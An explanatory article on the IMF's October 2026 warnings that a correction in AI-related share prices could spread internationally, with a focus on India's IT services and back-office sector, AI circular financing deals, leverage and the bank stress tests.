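# The IMF's October 2026 warning that a fall in AI markets could hit India

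## What are the IMF's autumn reports, and what does India's IT and back-office sector do?

Around its annual meetings in Bangkok in October 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned that a sharp fall in the share prices of companies tied to artificial intelligence (AI) could spread across borders. Indian media reported that this could hit India, and that the country's large industry providing software and office services to foreign companies was at risk. In the same week the IMF raised its growth forecast for India to 7%.

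### The IMF and its October documents

Forty-four countries founded the IMF in 1944, in the aftermath of the Great Depression. It now has 191 member countries and about 3,100 staff, and can lend roughly $1 trillion. Most of its money comes from members' subscriptions, which broadly reflect each country's place in the world economy. The Managing Director, currently Kristalina Georgieva, heads the staff and chairs the 25-member board that runs the organisation day to day.

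The IMF is best known for lending to countries in financial difficulty, but it also trains officials and monitors economies, which it calls surveillance. For some of this monitoring, IMF staff visit a single country, question its government and central bank, and give advice. They held 117 such consultations in the 2023/24 financial year, according to the IMF's *What We Do*. The rest covers the world or a region, and its main products are reports published on a regular schedule. The October 2026 documents are among these reports, although the regional ones also contain some analysis of individual countries.

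Three of them matter here. The *World Economic Outlook*, which appears twice a year, contains the IMF's growth forecasts. Staff gave the October edition the title "Resilience Under Strain, Urgent Choices". As Xinhua reported in *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026), they expected world growth to slow from 3.5% in 2025 to 3.1% in 2026 and to recover to 3.4% in 2027. For India they forecast 7.0% in both years. (The IMF counts India's years from April, so its "2026" is the fiscal year that Indians call FY27, from April 2026 to March 2027.)

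These numbers show what IMF staff think will happen if their assumptions hold. The October forecasts assume, for instance, that the Strait of Hormuz, a shipping route for Gulf oil which war has closed, reopens in March 2027. The IMF describes events that could lead to a different outcome separately, as risks. It could therefore raise its forecast for India and warn of a danger to India within a few days without contradicting itself. The 7% forecast is weak evidence about how India would fare if that danger became real.

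The *Global Financial Stability Report* covers the stability of the financial system and the weaknesses that might threaten it, while the *World Economic Outlook* covers trends and growth in the world economy, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2018), a British group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank. IMF staff also use the stability report to examine whether emerging-market borrowers can keep raising money, which matters for India. According to the schedule for the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2026* (2026), the chapters on hedge funds and on "tokenization" (recording the ownership of financial assets as digital tokens) came out on 6 and 8 October, and the chapter on current risks came out on 13 October.

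The third document, the outlook for Asia and the Pacific, covers both subjects for that region. According to AsiaOne's *IMF warns of slowing Asian growth, spillover from rising yields* (2026), its main forecasts are growth in Asia of 4.8% in 2026 and 4.4% in 2027, after 5.0% in 2025. The IMF expected growth in the advanced Asian economies to rise from 2.5% to 3.2% in 2026, mostly because of the AI boom. But it expected growth in emerging Asia, which includes India, to slow from 5.6% to 5.1% because of higher energy prices.

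The documents, speeches and press reports followed one another within two weeks:

- **7 October.** Georgieva gave a speech in Singapore to open the season. She described a world economy "pulled in two directions", by an energy shock that holds growth back and by AI investment that adds to demand. IANS's *IMF warns of AI, energy and debt crosscurrents* (2026), a report by an Indian news agency, also has her placing India with the United States and China: all three import more AI hardware than they export, and all three are building the infrastructure to become major AI providers.
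- **13 October.** The IMF released the *World Economic Outlook* and the main chapter of the *Global Financial Stability Report*. This was the second day of the IMF's *2026 Annual Meetings* (2026), which ran from 12 to 18 October.
- **15 October.** The IMF released the Asia-Pacific outlook. Georgieva published an article the same day on the financial risks of the AI boom, which Indian readers met the next morning in IANS's *IMF warns AI boom could spark market turmoil* (2026).
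- **19 October.** The day after the meetings closed, Business Today's *IMF warns AI market correction could hit India* (2026) presented the warning to Indian readers as one about their own country, and about its IT and back-office sector in particular.

### What the Indian sector sells

IT services firms build, run and maintain software and computer systems for client companies. Back-office firms handle support tasks such as answering customers' calls, keeping accounts and processing insurance claims. The industry calls this support work business process management (BPM), formerly business process outsourcing. Many large Indian companies do both.

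Figures for the sector's size usually come from its trade body, Nasscom, which has more than 3,500 member companies. Nasscom's *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) puts revenue at $315 billion for FY26 (the year to March 2026), up 6.1%. That total covers more than the two activities in the Business Today headline. The table compares Nasscom's estimates with the previous year's figures from India Business & Trade's *Beyond code*, an article by India's Trade Promotion Council.

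| Revenue, $ billion | FY25 | FY26 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| IT services | 143 | 149 |
| Back-office work (BPM) | 55 | 59 |
| Engineering and R&D | 59 | 63 |
| Software products | 21 | 23 |
| Hardware | 19 | 21 |
| Total | 297 | 315 |

IT services and back-office work together come to $208 billion, about two thirds of the total. IT services is the largest segment and the slowest-growing, at a little over 4%.

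Nasscom published the $315 billion figure for FY26 in February 2026, before the fiscal year had ended. It first estimated FY25 revenue at $282.6 billion and later raised that by about 5%, to $297 billion, so the FY26 total is best treated as a good approximation.

Most of the sector's revenue comes from exports. Nasscom estimates them at $246 billion, or 78% of revenue, and almost 60% of them go to the United States, according to NITI Aayog's *India's Technology Services* (2026), a roadmap from the Indian government's policy think tank. Sales within India are growing faster than exports, but from a much smaller base.

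The sector employs 5.95 million people by Nasscom's count, which includes staff at foreign companies' own Indian offices. India Business & Trade reports that the sector expected to add a net 135,000 jobs in FY26, close to the 133,000 added the year before. The expected increase is 2.3%, well below revenue growth.

NITI Aayog puts the sector at nearly 7% of gross domestic product (GDP). This widely quoted share goes with an older revenue figure of about $265 billion, and seems to be that revenue divided by the size of the economy, then roughly $3.9 trillion. GDP counts only the value that an industry adds, after subtracting what it buys from others, so the sector's share would be smaller on a strict measure. It would still be large for an industry that employs under six million people in a country of more than 1.4 billion.

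### How the firms earn money

The traditional business depends on wages being lower in India than in its clients' countries. Suppose, with invented figures, that an American insurer would spend $90 an hour to employ a programmer at home. An Indian contractor offers one for $35, spends $25 of that on salary, office space, training and time between projects, and keeps $10. The insurer saves more than half, and the programmer earns a good salary by Indian standards. Economists call this labour arbitrage, which means buying work where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. The Core, an Indian business news site, says back-office firms have long relied on it, and NITI Aayog lists "cost arbitrage" among the strengths behind the whole sector's growth.

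In the simplest arrangement, the contractor bills clients for hours worked. Revenue then depends on how many people the firm can place with clients, for how many hours and at what rate, so a firm that wants to grow has to hire. It also has little reason to finish a job with fewer people, since fewer hours mean a smaller bill. Some contracts have a fixed price instead, and the NITI Aayog roadmap urges firms to move from billable hours to payment by results. But income still depends enough on headcount that investors watch hiring closely.

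Contractors also earn mostly in foreign currency but spend largely in rupees. Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026) examines the ten largest listed firms: Coforge, Firstsource Solutions, HCL Technologies, Infosys, LTIMindtree, Mphasis, Persistent Systems, Tata Consultancy Services, Tech Mahindra and Wipro. Excluding their subsidiaries, these companies took 95.5% of their FY26 sales in foreign currency. Much of their payroll is in rupees, so a weaker rupee tends to raise their profits, while budget cuts by clients abroad directly lower their sales.

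### Contractors and capability centres

A foreign company that wants work done in India can hire a contractor or open its own office there, which the industry calls a global capability centre. An American bank, for example, might pay Infosys to maintain its payments software, or it might hire the same engineers in Bengaluru directly. Infosys is listed in India, and its profit on the work goes to its shareholders. A centre's "revenue" is mostly what its parent pays it to cover its costs plus a margin.

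India had 2,117 of these centres in FY26, with revenue of $98.4 billion and more than 2.36 million staff, according to IANS's *India's GCC industry records revenue of $98.4 billion in FY26* (2026). The figures come from Zinnov, a consultancy, and Awfis, which rents out office space and so has an interest in the centres' growth. If the staff count is comparable with Nasscom's, about two in five of the sector's employees now work directly for a foreign company. FY26 revenue almost reached the level once forecast for 2030. Business Standard's *India to add 800 GCCs, 1 million jobs by 2030* (2026) reports that the research firm Everest Group expects rapid expansion to continue.

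Low wages drew the first centres to India, but they may not explain why so many have stayed. V. Anantha Nageswaran, the government's chief economic adviser, told an industry conference in July, "These centers first came to India for cost; they stayed for capability," as reported in IANS's *India hosts half of the world's GCCs* (2026). He put their contribution at nearly 2% of GDP. According to the Zinnov and Awfis study, nearly half of the centres do at least as much advanced work as their company's headquarters. That is the sector's own view, but the growth in the number of centres is hard to explain by cheap call handling alone.

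The contractors have meanwhile grown more slowly than India's software exports. India's central bank recorded software services exports of $203.7 billion in FY26, up 12.8%. (Nasscom's export total is higher because it covers the wider technology industry.) The combined revenue of the ten largest listed firms rose only 3.6%, to $93.3 billion. Business Standard calculates that this revenue equalled 45.8% of software exports, the lowest proportion in 20 years, down from a peak of 71.9% in FY18. The newspaper says the spread of capability centres may be one explanation. An analyst it quotes, G Chokkalingam of Equinomics Research, has no doubt that the centres have taken market share.

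Because of this split, the share prices reported in news about "Indian IT" are those of the contractors, which do a shrinking part of the work. Infosys can have a poor year while engineers in Bengaluru have a good one, if the work has moved to a client's own office. A foreign company might also shrink its Indian centre without affecting any Indian share price.

### Correction, spillover and portfolio flows

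A **correction** is a marked fall in asset prices after they have risen faster than earnings seemed to justify. A share is a claim on a company's future profits. If its price doubles while profits grow by a tenth, buyers are counting on much larger profits later. When they lose some of that confidence, the price drops, even if profits haven't fallen. Calling a fall a correction implies that the earlier price was wrong, which is usually clear only afterwards. A single day's fall is not enough to count as one. Japan's Nikkei share index fell by nearly 5% on 15 October, as the IMF released its Asian outlook, amid worries about AI profits and American interest rates. Whether such a fall is the start of a larger one depends on the following weeks.

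IMF staff also use the word "correction" more loosely. AsiaOne reports that they are concerned about a correction in AI *demand*, meaning fewer orders for chips, servers and the other hardware that Asian factories supply. Share prices and orders would probably fall together, but lower share prices hurt investors everywhere, while lower orders hurt the countries that make the equipment. India makes little of this equipment. From here on, "correction" refers to share prices.

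A **spillover** is the effect of a shock in one country's markets or economy on another country. One example in the October outlook is government borrowing. If investors demand a higher yield, or rate of return, to hold American or Japanese government bonds, they will demand a higher yield from Asian governments too. Those governments then pay more interest on new debt even if nothing has changed in their own economies.

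**Portfolio flows** are cross-border purchases and sales of shares and bonds. They differ from direct investment, in which a foreign company builds or buys a business to run. Closing a capability centre, which is a direct investment, takes months, while a fund in New York can sell its Indian shares in minutes. The fund then exchanges the rupees it receives for dollars, so heavy selling pushes down both share prices and the currency. The two can also move in opposite directions. The IMF found foreign investment into Asia generally strong in 2026, even as some portfolio investors pulled money out of South Korean technology shares.

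## What did the IMF say about India in October 2026?

In October 2026 IMF officials warned that a correction in AI-related shares could cause losses around the world, and they urged emerging economies in general to prepare. The specific claims about India come from a Business Today headline of 19 October, which says that, according to the IMF, an AI correction could hit India and the country's IT and back-office sector faces risks. Senior officials published the general warning under their own names, but neither the headline nor the summary below it identifies an official, a document or an occasion for the claims about India.

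### The 19 October report

The one-sentence summary places the warning alongside three risks to global financial stability that the IMF was describing at the time: rising government bond yields, a correction in AI-driven share markets, and cyberattacks. It calls these risks "interconnected". The only hedge in the headline is the word "could". Neither the headline nor the summary gives a probability, a date, or an estimate of how far Indian shares might fall or how much business the sector might lose.

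Business Today's story probably drew on the *Global Financial Stability Report* of 13 October, or on someone who worked on it, because the three dangers it lists are the main risks in that report. The Asia-Pacific outlook, published two days later, instead warned of the energy shock from the Iran war, a correction in the AI boom, and spillovers from rising bond yields, according to AsiaOne. Business Today's summary mentions cyberattacks and leaves out energy.

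That inference is not strong. The summary says the warning "comes as" the IMF flags the three dangers, a phrase journalists often use to add background from elsewhere. An official from another department could have made the remarks about India, with the stability report included only as context. The story's search keywords are poor evidence of what an official said, because editors choose keywords to attract readers, but they include "emerging markets capital outflows", which suggests that the story dealt with money leaving emerging markets as a group.

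### What IMF officials wrote

The IMF titled the main chapter of its stability report "Beneath the Resilience: Rising Risks, Unresolved Vulnerabilities". 耿 and 刘 (2026) of China's Xinhua news agency summarise its argument in *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* ("IMF calls for action against three major financial stability risks"). Markets have held up well, with solid growth, strong company profits and fairly easy borrowing conditions, but risks have risen. If AI investment and profitability weaken, the prices of AI-related assets could fall, and heavy borrowing and concentrated holdings would make the fall worse.

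The report says the three dangers do not necessarily threaten financial stability by themselves. They threaten the whole system if weaknesses in financial markets amplify them, which could hurt lending and, in turn, the economy. A fall in AI shares might therefore cost their owners a great deal but do little other damage. It would do much more if those owners had borrowed to buy the shares and had to sell other assets, perhaps Indian ones, to repay their lenders.

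Two officials from the IMF's Monetary and Capital Markets Department presented the report in an article the same day. In it, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, discuss emerging and developing economies as a group. They make two observations about them:

- Bond yields in these economies have risen, but the spreads over advanced economies remain fairly narrow. A spread is the extra yield that investors demand for holding the riskier bond. If a safe bond yields 5% and an emerging economy's bond yields 7%, the spread is two percentage points. A narrow spread means cheap borrowing today. It also means that borrowing costs could rise quickly if investors became more cautious, even if yields in advanced economies stayed where they were.
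- Recent global shocks have reduced these economies' buffers, leaving them less able to absorb another one. Buffers include foreign currency reserves and room in the government's budget.

Vamvakidis and Wu advise these economies to rebuild their buffers while money is still easy to raise. All of this applies to India, which the IMF classes as an emerging economy. But the group also includes China, Gulf oil exporters and small island states, so a statement about the whole group is of little use in judging how badly any one member would suffer.

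Two days later, the IMF's Managing Director wrote in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* that "in a severe scenario" a correction could cascade through AI companies, which have borrowed heavily and invested in one another (Georgieva, 2026). Because investors in many countries own AI assets, "the losses could spread around the world." In this account, the damage to a country depends on how much its residents have invested in AI, not on foreigners pulling money out or on the country's exports.

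Some Indian coverage kept this global scope. IANS, for example, reported that Georgieva's article warned of risks to financial markets if investment, corporate borrowing and hopes of profit outpace actual productivity gains.

### The warning to Thailand

The IMF gave Thailand a similar warning on 13 October, and in this case the speaker and the occasion are known. According to the Thai business news site bangkokbiznews (2026), Wu, an assistant director in the department, discussed what an AI correction would mean for Thailand, a major exporter of AI hardware, while presenting the stability report to the press with Vamvakidis and a colleague, Caio Ferreira. The site's headline was that the IMF had warned Thailand of an AI correction that could hit its currency and cause capital outflows.

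He began with trade. Thailand's hardware exports have helped it pay for more expensive energy and have contributed to a current account surplus, meaning roughly that the country earns more from abroad than it spends there. A correction would therefore affect more than the exporters, and could damage confidence, weaken the currency and put pressure on investors to move money out of the country.

The first part of this argument does not apply to India, which imports more AI hardware than it exports. The nearest Indian equivalent is software services, whose exports also help pay for imported energy. Fewer orders for AI servers would immediately reduce Thai exports, but Indian software exports would fall only if an AI correction led foreign clients to spend less on IT.

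The second part could apply to any emerging economy where foreigners hold many shares and bonds. The IMF's advice was general too. According to bangkokbiznews, it told emerging economies, including Thailand, to build resilience before a shock arrives and to let the exchange rate absorb some of the impact. When investors sell a country's assets and its currency falls, its exports become cheaper and its imports more expensive. Demand shifts towards local producers, which limits the damage, and the central bank does not have to use up its reserves defending the old rate. But imported oil also becomes more expensive, which is awkward for India in a year when energy prices are already high.

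The part of the warning about currencies and outflows does not seem specific to India. The IMF gave it to emerging economies generally, and a Thai news site ran it as a headline about Thailand six days before Business Today published one about India. An Indian journalist who asked the same question might well have received a similar answer, with IT services instead of hardware. That would explain both halves of the Business Today headline, but it is a guess.

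### Two claims in one headline

The headline's claim about the IT and back-office sector is more specific to India than the other claim, but it can be read in two ways. A correction might hurt the sector by making foreign clients poorer or more cautious, so that they cut their IT budgets. Or AI itself might hurt the sector by doing work that clients now pay Indian firms to do.

The IMF had raised the second concern in general terms, separately from its warning about share prices. Georgieva cites IMF research on Asia and the Pacific showing that demand for workers had fallen by about 10% in highly AI-exposed occupations (jobs where AI can do or help with many tasks). Demand for people who can use AI was growing. She also wrote that AI had so far had "no apparent impact on the job market" as a whole, and that it was too early to predict the toll on employment. The 10% figure covers a set of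 occupations across a region, and does not measure the Indian sector's sales or layoffs.

In March, Business Today published *Labour market faces an AI tsunami, says IMF Managing Director Kristalina Georgieva* (Zarabi, 2026), an interview from the sidelines of an AI summit in New Delhi. It covered India's ambitions in AI and what governments should do as the technology changes work. The October headline may combine this older worry about jobs with the newer one about markets.

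The distinction matters because the cause of one danger can make the other less likely. If AI shares fall because companies find that AI can do less of their work than they had hoped, Indian firms' clients may have smaller budgets. But those clients would still need people to maintain their software and process their claims, and Indian firms would keep more of that work. If AI takes over those tasks instead, Indian firms could lose business while AI shares go on rising.

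Both could also happen at once. Shares can fall even when AI works well, if profits are large but smaller than investors expected. Georgieva mentions cyberattacks and unsettling incidents involving frontier models (the most capable AI systems) as other possible triggers, and Vamvakidis and Wu point out that higher bond yields could lower the value of AI-related assets. Clients might then cut their budgets and hand more of the remaining work to AI, which would be the worst combination for the sector. But evidence that AI is replacing Indian workers is not evidence of a coming correction, or vice versa.

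### The 7% growth forecast

The IMF viewed India's economy favourably in October 2026. The *World Economic Outlook* of 13 October forecast that India would grow 7.0% in both FY27 and FY28, more than twice the 3.1% forecast for the world in 2026. It raised the world forecast by only 0.1 percentage points, according to 耿 and 刘.

The IMF's growth forecast for India had risen considerably since the start of the year. In January the IMF expected growth to slow to 6.4% in FY27 and FY28 as temporary supports faded, according to *IMF cautions on AI, raises India outlook*, an article by Prasad, a journalist at the Indian newspaper Mint.

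| IMF forecast made in | FY26 | FY27 | FY28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 6.6% | – | – |
| January 2026 | 7.3% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| October 2026 | – | 7.0% | 7.0% |

The 0.6-point increase for FY27 and FY28 took place over nine months. The IMF normally also issues forecasts in April and July, so the October upgrade alone may have been smaller.

Some of the increase may also reflect a change in how India measures its economy. The statistics ministry has revised its GDP figures and moved them to a new base year, the year whose prices it uses to adjust for inflation. Such a revision can change measured growth even if people produce the same amount. Krishna Srinivasan, who directs the IMF's Asia and Pacific Department, said during the week of the meetings that the changes in method were "entirely consistent" with IMF advice, according to Business Today's *IMF applauds India GDP data revamp,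 says strong fundamentals cushioned energy shock* (2026). His endorsement supports the quality of the new figures, but it isn't evidence of how much of the higher forecast comes from them.

With its January forecast, the IMF also warned that investors might reconsider how much AI would raise productivity, and that this could cause an "abrupt financial market correction". Prasad reports that the IMF expected such a correction to spread from AI companies to other parts of the market and reduce household wealth. So when the IMF combined a better forecast for India with a warning about AI shares in October, it was repeating a concern it had raised in January. The nine months between the two forecasts are weak evidence against the warning, because the IMF had said that a correction could happen and had not predicted when.

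A growth forecast can improve even as the risk of a bad year rises. Suppose, with invented figures, that India's economy grows by 5% in a year with an AI correction. In January the IMF expects 6.4% growth without a correction and puts the chance of one at 5%, which gives a probability-weighted average of 6.33%. By October it expects 7.0% without a correction, but the chance of one has tripled to 15%. The weighted average still rises to 6.70%.

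The IMF's published forecast corresponds to the 7.0% in this example, so readers can't tell from it how likely a correction is or how much growth India would lose in one.

India's response to the energy shock is slightly better evidence, because it concerns a real shock. According to the headline of Business Today's report on Srinivasan's remarks, the IMF credited "strong fundamentals" with cushioning the blow. A country that copes well with one shock may be well placed for the next, especially if it coped for general reasons, such as low debt or a sound banking system.

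But expensive energy affects India by raising the cost of its imports, while a correction would act through investors and clients' budgets. Coping with high energy prices may also have used up some of India's protection against a correction. Vamvakidis and Wu raise this concern about emerging economies in general, writing that recent shocks have reduced buffers. If India spent reserves to support the rupee, or public money to hold down fuel prices, it would have less of both to cope with a fall in AI shares.

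## Why does the IMF think AI-related shares could fall sharply?

IMF officials think AI-related shares could fall sharply because the prices depend on profits that companies have yet to earn. Companies and investors have also borrowed heavily, expecting those profits. If the profits fall short, this borrowing could spread losses from a few companies to lenders and investors elsewhere. The IMF describes this as a risk and does not say when it might happen.

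### Spending now, profits later

Hyperscalers, the largest cloud-computing companies, lead the AI boom by building data centres. They use some of the computing power themselves and rent out the rest. Georgieva writes that investment in AI will probably exceed investment in the railways, the electricity grid and the internet. The world is on course to spend nearly $1 trillion on AI in 2026, according to IANS's *Gita Gopinath warns of correction in AI boom* (2026).

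Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, reports that this spending is already supporting the world economy by offsetting the energy shock from the war in the Middle East, even with oil above $100 a barrel. The larger benefit should come later, as businesses learn to use AI. Georgieva thinks it could add about half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade, but cautions that such transformations "rarely happen overnight". Hyperscalers pay for a data centre when they build it, but may wait years for enough customers. If customers arrive late, shares priced for early profits will fall, even if AI proves as useful as its developers hoped.

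Hyperscalers are borrowing more to fund construction. Georgieva's main evidence is that their share of new investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default, rose from less than 1% to 10% in two years. The companies' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, is shrinking fast, according to Colliander (2026) in *IMF: Belånad AI-boom hotar världens marknader* ("IMF: Debt-fuelled AI boom threatens the world's markets"), an article on the Swedish business site Realtid.

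The rise to 10% is less alarming than it looks because it concerns new bonds, not total debt, and hyperscalers have large older businesses whose profits can help repay what they borrow. A fall in the share price also doesn't entitle holders of ordinary bonds to early repayment. But a company with little spare cash needs lenders to keep lending. If borrowing became expensive, hyperscalers might build less, and their suppliers would lose orders.

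The IMF has become more concerned about a fall in AI markets as companies have used more debt to pay for the boom. In October 2025 its chief economist at the time, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, told Reuters that the boom relied mainly on equity (money from owners and shareholders) rather than loans, so a correction would not necessarily spread to the financial system. In April 2026 IMF staff wrote that AI investment could slow and hurt firms that relied on circular financing, but that the effect on financial stability "appears modest currently". In October 2026 the IMF's stability report listed an AI correction as one of its three main risks.

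### Circular deals

In a circular deal, one AI company funds another, which then buys the first company's products. A hyperscaler might invest in an AI developer that rents computing power from it. Chipmakers make similar deals. Gita Gopinath, a Harvard professor and former IMF chief economist, cites Nvidia, which invests in AI developers that use the money to buy its chips.

Vamvakidis and Wu describe an IMF review of 14 such deals since 2023. The deals involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. Colliander says most of the equity came from hyperscalers and went to financially weaker AI companies. Even if those companies spent all $950 billion on keeping their promises, they would need another $450 billion from customers or new investors.

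The deals may be sound. Suppliers in many industries lend to their customers, and a hyperscaler that expects a developer to succeed has good reason to want a stake in it. But if the developer disappoints, the hyperscaler can lose both as an investor and as a supplier. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hyperscaler invests $10 billion in a developer, which promises to buy $15 billion of computing. The hyperscaler's shareholders now count on a valuable stake and $15 billion of sales. If too few people pay for the developer's products, the stake loses value and the sales fall through. Any debt the companies took on in expectation of those sales also becomes riskier.

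Such deals also make demand harder to judge. A developer's purchase of computing is weaker evidence that anyone outside the industry wants its product if it pays with the hyperscaler's own money rather than with fees from its customers.

The industry's concentration increases these risks. Georgieva describes it as highly concentrated, with hyperscalers investing in the same few developers that rent their data centres. Trouble at one large developer could therefore affect several of its investors and suppliers at once. If hyperscalers rented computing power to hundreds of small developers instead, they could lose several without much harm.

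### How borrowing spreads the losses

Leverage, or investing with borrowed money, increases both gains and losses and can force an investor to sell at a bad time. Suppose a hedge fund has $25 million of its own, borrows $75 million and buys $100 million of AI shares. Its lender requires the fund's own money to make up at least a quarter of the holding. If the shares fall by 10%, the holding is worth $90 million and the fund's own part shrinks to $15 million, or a sixth. The lender then makes a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral. If the fund has neither, it has to sell $30 million of shares to repay part of the loan and get back to a quarter.

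So a 10% fall has forced the fund to sell a third of its remaining holdings. Those sales push the price down further and may trigger margin calls at other funds. An investor who had bought the same shares without borrowing would have lost 10% and would not have been forced to sell.

Investors have been borrowing more to buy shares. According to Colliander, hedge funds' gross share positions and margin borrowing have grown from 10% to about 15% of the advanced economies' GDP since 2024. Small investors have taken similar risks through leveraged funds, which multiply the daily gains and losses of the shares they track. Single companies' shares now make up 28% of what these funds hold, up from 16%, as small investors have used the funds to bet on AI.

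Losses on AI investments have already led to forced selling once, on a small scale. In July 2026 the hedge fund Situational Awareness lost money on concentrated AI investments made largely with borrowed money, received margin calls and had to sell. IMF staff cite the case as an example of the danger. They still described markets as resilient three months later, however, which is mild evidence against the gloomiest predictions.

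Hedge funds in crowded trades (where many hold the same investment) could pass losses on to their prime brokers, the banks that lend to them and handle their trades, according to a summary of the October report reproduced in Slashdot's *IMF Warns of the Real AI Threat* (2026). American banks' loans to nonbank financial firms grew by 18% this year, and their exposure to private equity and private credit by 30%, according to World Socialist Web Site's *IMF report details a financial system with rising risks and vulnerabilities* (2026), a hostile commentary that quotes the report. The IMF itself concludes that these exposures do not seem dangerous to the whole system by themselves, but could cause meaningful losses under severe stress.

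Pension funds and insurers add to the problem because many of them rely on the same asset managers and hold more investments that are hard to sell quickly. If they all need cash at the same time, they will sell whatever they can, including assets unrelated to AI.

Shares outside AI have had a mixed year, so a fall in AI shares might not immediately drag them down, Vamvakidis told reporters on 13 October. He worries more about the later effects, according to *IMF答一财* (2026) ("The IMF answers Yicai"), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. People who own AI shares would feel poorer and spend less, companies would invest less, and the weaker economy would then lower other asset prices. Investors are also unusually willing to take risks at present, so they could become much more cautious.

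IMF staff expect the damage to differ between countries. Advanced Asian share markets move most closely with AI shares, while markets in the euro area, Britain and most emerging economies respond less. But investors even in these places could lose money directly, because many bought far more shares in American AI giants between 2022 and 2026. A country's share index can therefore look safe while its pension funds are not. (India's own exposure is a separate matter, since foreigners' decisions about Indian shares also count.)

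### What could start a correction

The most obvious trigger is disappointing results. Georgieva writes that if AI developers' revenue or earnings are very disappointing, expectations could weaken and share prices could fall. Sales could double and still disappoint investors who had expected them to triple.

In the stability report, IMF staff also see growing evidence that AI may need less capital than expected, and signs that its economic benefits may be smaller, according to Hedgeweek's *IMF warns of AI correction and rising bond yields*. Cheaper AI would help the businesses that use it, but it would hurt companies that had borrowed to build data centres nobody needed, and chipmakers whose customers cancelled their orders.

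The other triggers Georgieva identified would damage confidence. An unsettling incident involving a frontier model might lead customers to delay using AI, or governments to restrict it. A major cyberattack could stop payments or trading, or cut people off from their deposits. These events are harder to foresee than weak sales, and either could start a correction even if every company had met its targets.

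### Bond yields and cyberattacks

The stability report lists an AI correction, rising government bond yields and cyberattacks as separate dangers, but each can make the others worse. Higher yields, for example, lower the value of AI shares more than that of most shares, because AI shares depend heavily on distant profits. Investors value a future profit by working out how much they would have to put in a safe investment today to end up with the same sum. If safe investments pay 4% a year, $100 due in ten years is worth about $68 now. At 6% it is worth about $56, a fall of 17%. The same rise in yields takes only 2% off the value of $100 due next year.

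Yields are already rising, partly because expensive energy has revived inflation. Colliander reports that 14 of 33 major central banks have raised interest rates since the second quarter began, compared with two in the first quarter. Governments and companies are also competing for lenders, and central banks are reducing their bond holdings, which leaves more bonds for investors who will buy only at a good price. According to Hedgeweek, these pressures have not seriously disrupted the market so far, and some hedge funds have reduced their borrowing without causing wider trouble.

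Government bonds have often protected investors when shares fell, because frightened investors bought them and pushed up their price. In April, IMF staff warned that frequent supply shocks, such as jumps in energy prices, had weakened this protection. Such shocks raise inflation and slow growth, so shares and bonds can fall together. A leveraged investor who had counted on one to offset the other would then have to sell both. Lower bond prices also reduce the value of the collateral investors have given lenders, which can lead to more margin calls.

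AI also adds to the third danger by helping attackers find and exploit software flaws faster. In more than 70% of reported cases in 2026, software makers had almost no time to repair a flaw before attackers used it, according to Vamvakidis and Wu. That is more than double the share in 2021, when software makers typically had close to 300 days. In May the IMF warned that extreme losses from a cyberattack could "trigger funding strains, raise solvency concerns, and disrupt broader markets", as quoted in The Star's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI-powered threats to global financial system* (2026). A bank without access to its systems could not easily lend to a fund facing a margin call.

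The reverse links are weaker. A fall in AI shares would not cause a cyberattack, and it might lower government bond yields if inflation eased. All three could happen together, but the IMF's case doesn't depend on that.

### How bad could it be?

The *World Economic Outlook* contains a scenario in which AI investment unwinds by 2028. Global GDP would be lower by up to 0.4 percentage points, investment by up to 1.3 and consumption by up to 0.6, according to Yicai. Consumption would fall because households would have lost wealth. The effect on GDP is modest, equal to about six weeks' growth at the 3.4% annual rate the IMF forecasts for 2027.

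The stability report tests banks against a harsher scenario, in which an AI correction coincides with a jump in bond yields. Colliander reports that the banks' core capital ratio would fall by about 1.5 percentage points to around 11.5%. This ratio compares shareholders' money, which absorbs losses, with a bank's assets weighted by risk. This would still leave most banks with a reasonable cushion, but banks with 22% of the world's banking assets would be below regulatory limits, compared with 18% in the previous year's test.

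These numbers do not point to a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis, but they are less reassuring about hedge funds and private lenders, which are not banks and have taken on much of the new risk. How far a correction spread would depend on how much those firms had to sell and whether others were willing to buy, which is hard to model. Vamvakidis also told reporters that how bad things became would depend on the details.

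Governments would also have less room to help than in earlier crises. Vamvakidis said that they had little left in their budgets, and that central banks would concentrate on inflation unless the shock pushed prices down. A collapse in AI investment would reduce demand, and if inflation fell as a result, central banks could cut interest rates.

Gopinath expects a heavier blow to the United States, where spending depends a good deal on wealth from AI shares. She said in a podcast interview, reported by IANS on 8 November, that a large correction could reduce American growth to zero or below. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the IMF forecasts American growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027. The United States accounts for roughly 15% of the world economy by the IMF's weights, so losing all that growth would lower world growth by about a third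 of a percentage point, even if no other country were affected. That is nearly all of the global loss in the IMF's scenario, so Gopinath either has a larger correction in mind than the IMF does or thinks that a correction would do more damage.

### Can AI companies earn enough?

The best argument against a correction is that the companies driving the boom already make a lot of money. Vamvakidis and Wu call these companies' earnings growth exceptional, and such profits justify at least part of the rise in share prices.

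However, suppliers' profits are weaker evidence than they seem. A chipmaker earns money when a hyperscaler builds a data centre, whether or not anyone later pays enough to use it. AI developers still have to collect enough from their own customers to meet their commitments.

Even a fast-growing developer can commit to paying more than it can afford. Suppose, with invented figures, that one has revenue of $20 billion a year and has agreed to pay $30 billion a year for computing over ten years. It has to keep growing to meet those payments. They would be much easier to afford if its revenue quadrupled, but if growth stalled, it might have to renegotiate or raise more money, and its suppliers would have to lower their own forecasts.

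Gopinath's objection would hold even if demand for AI were very strong. Several companies are spending enormous sums to sell similar products, and competition between them could keep prices too low for all of them to recover their investment. She said "it's hard to explain" how each of them could make the profits needed. Businesses that use AI would gain from the low prices, at the expense of the shareholders and lenders who had funded it. Similarly, railways transformed economies in the nineteenth century, but many of their investors lost money.

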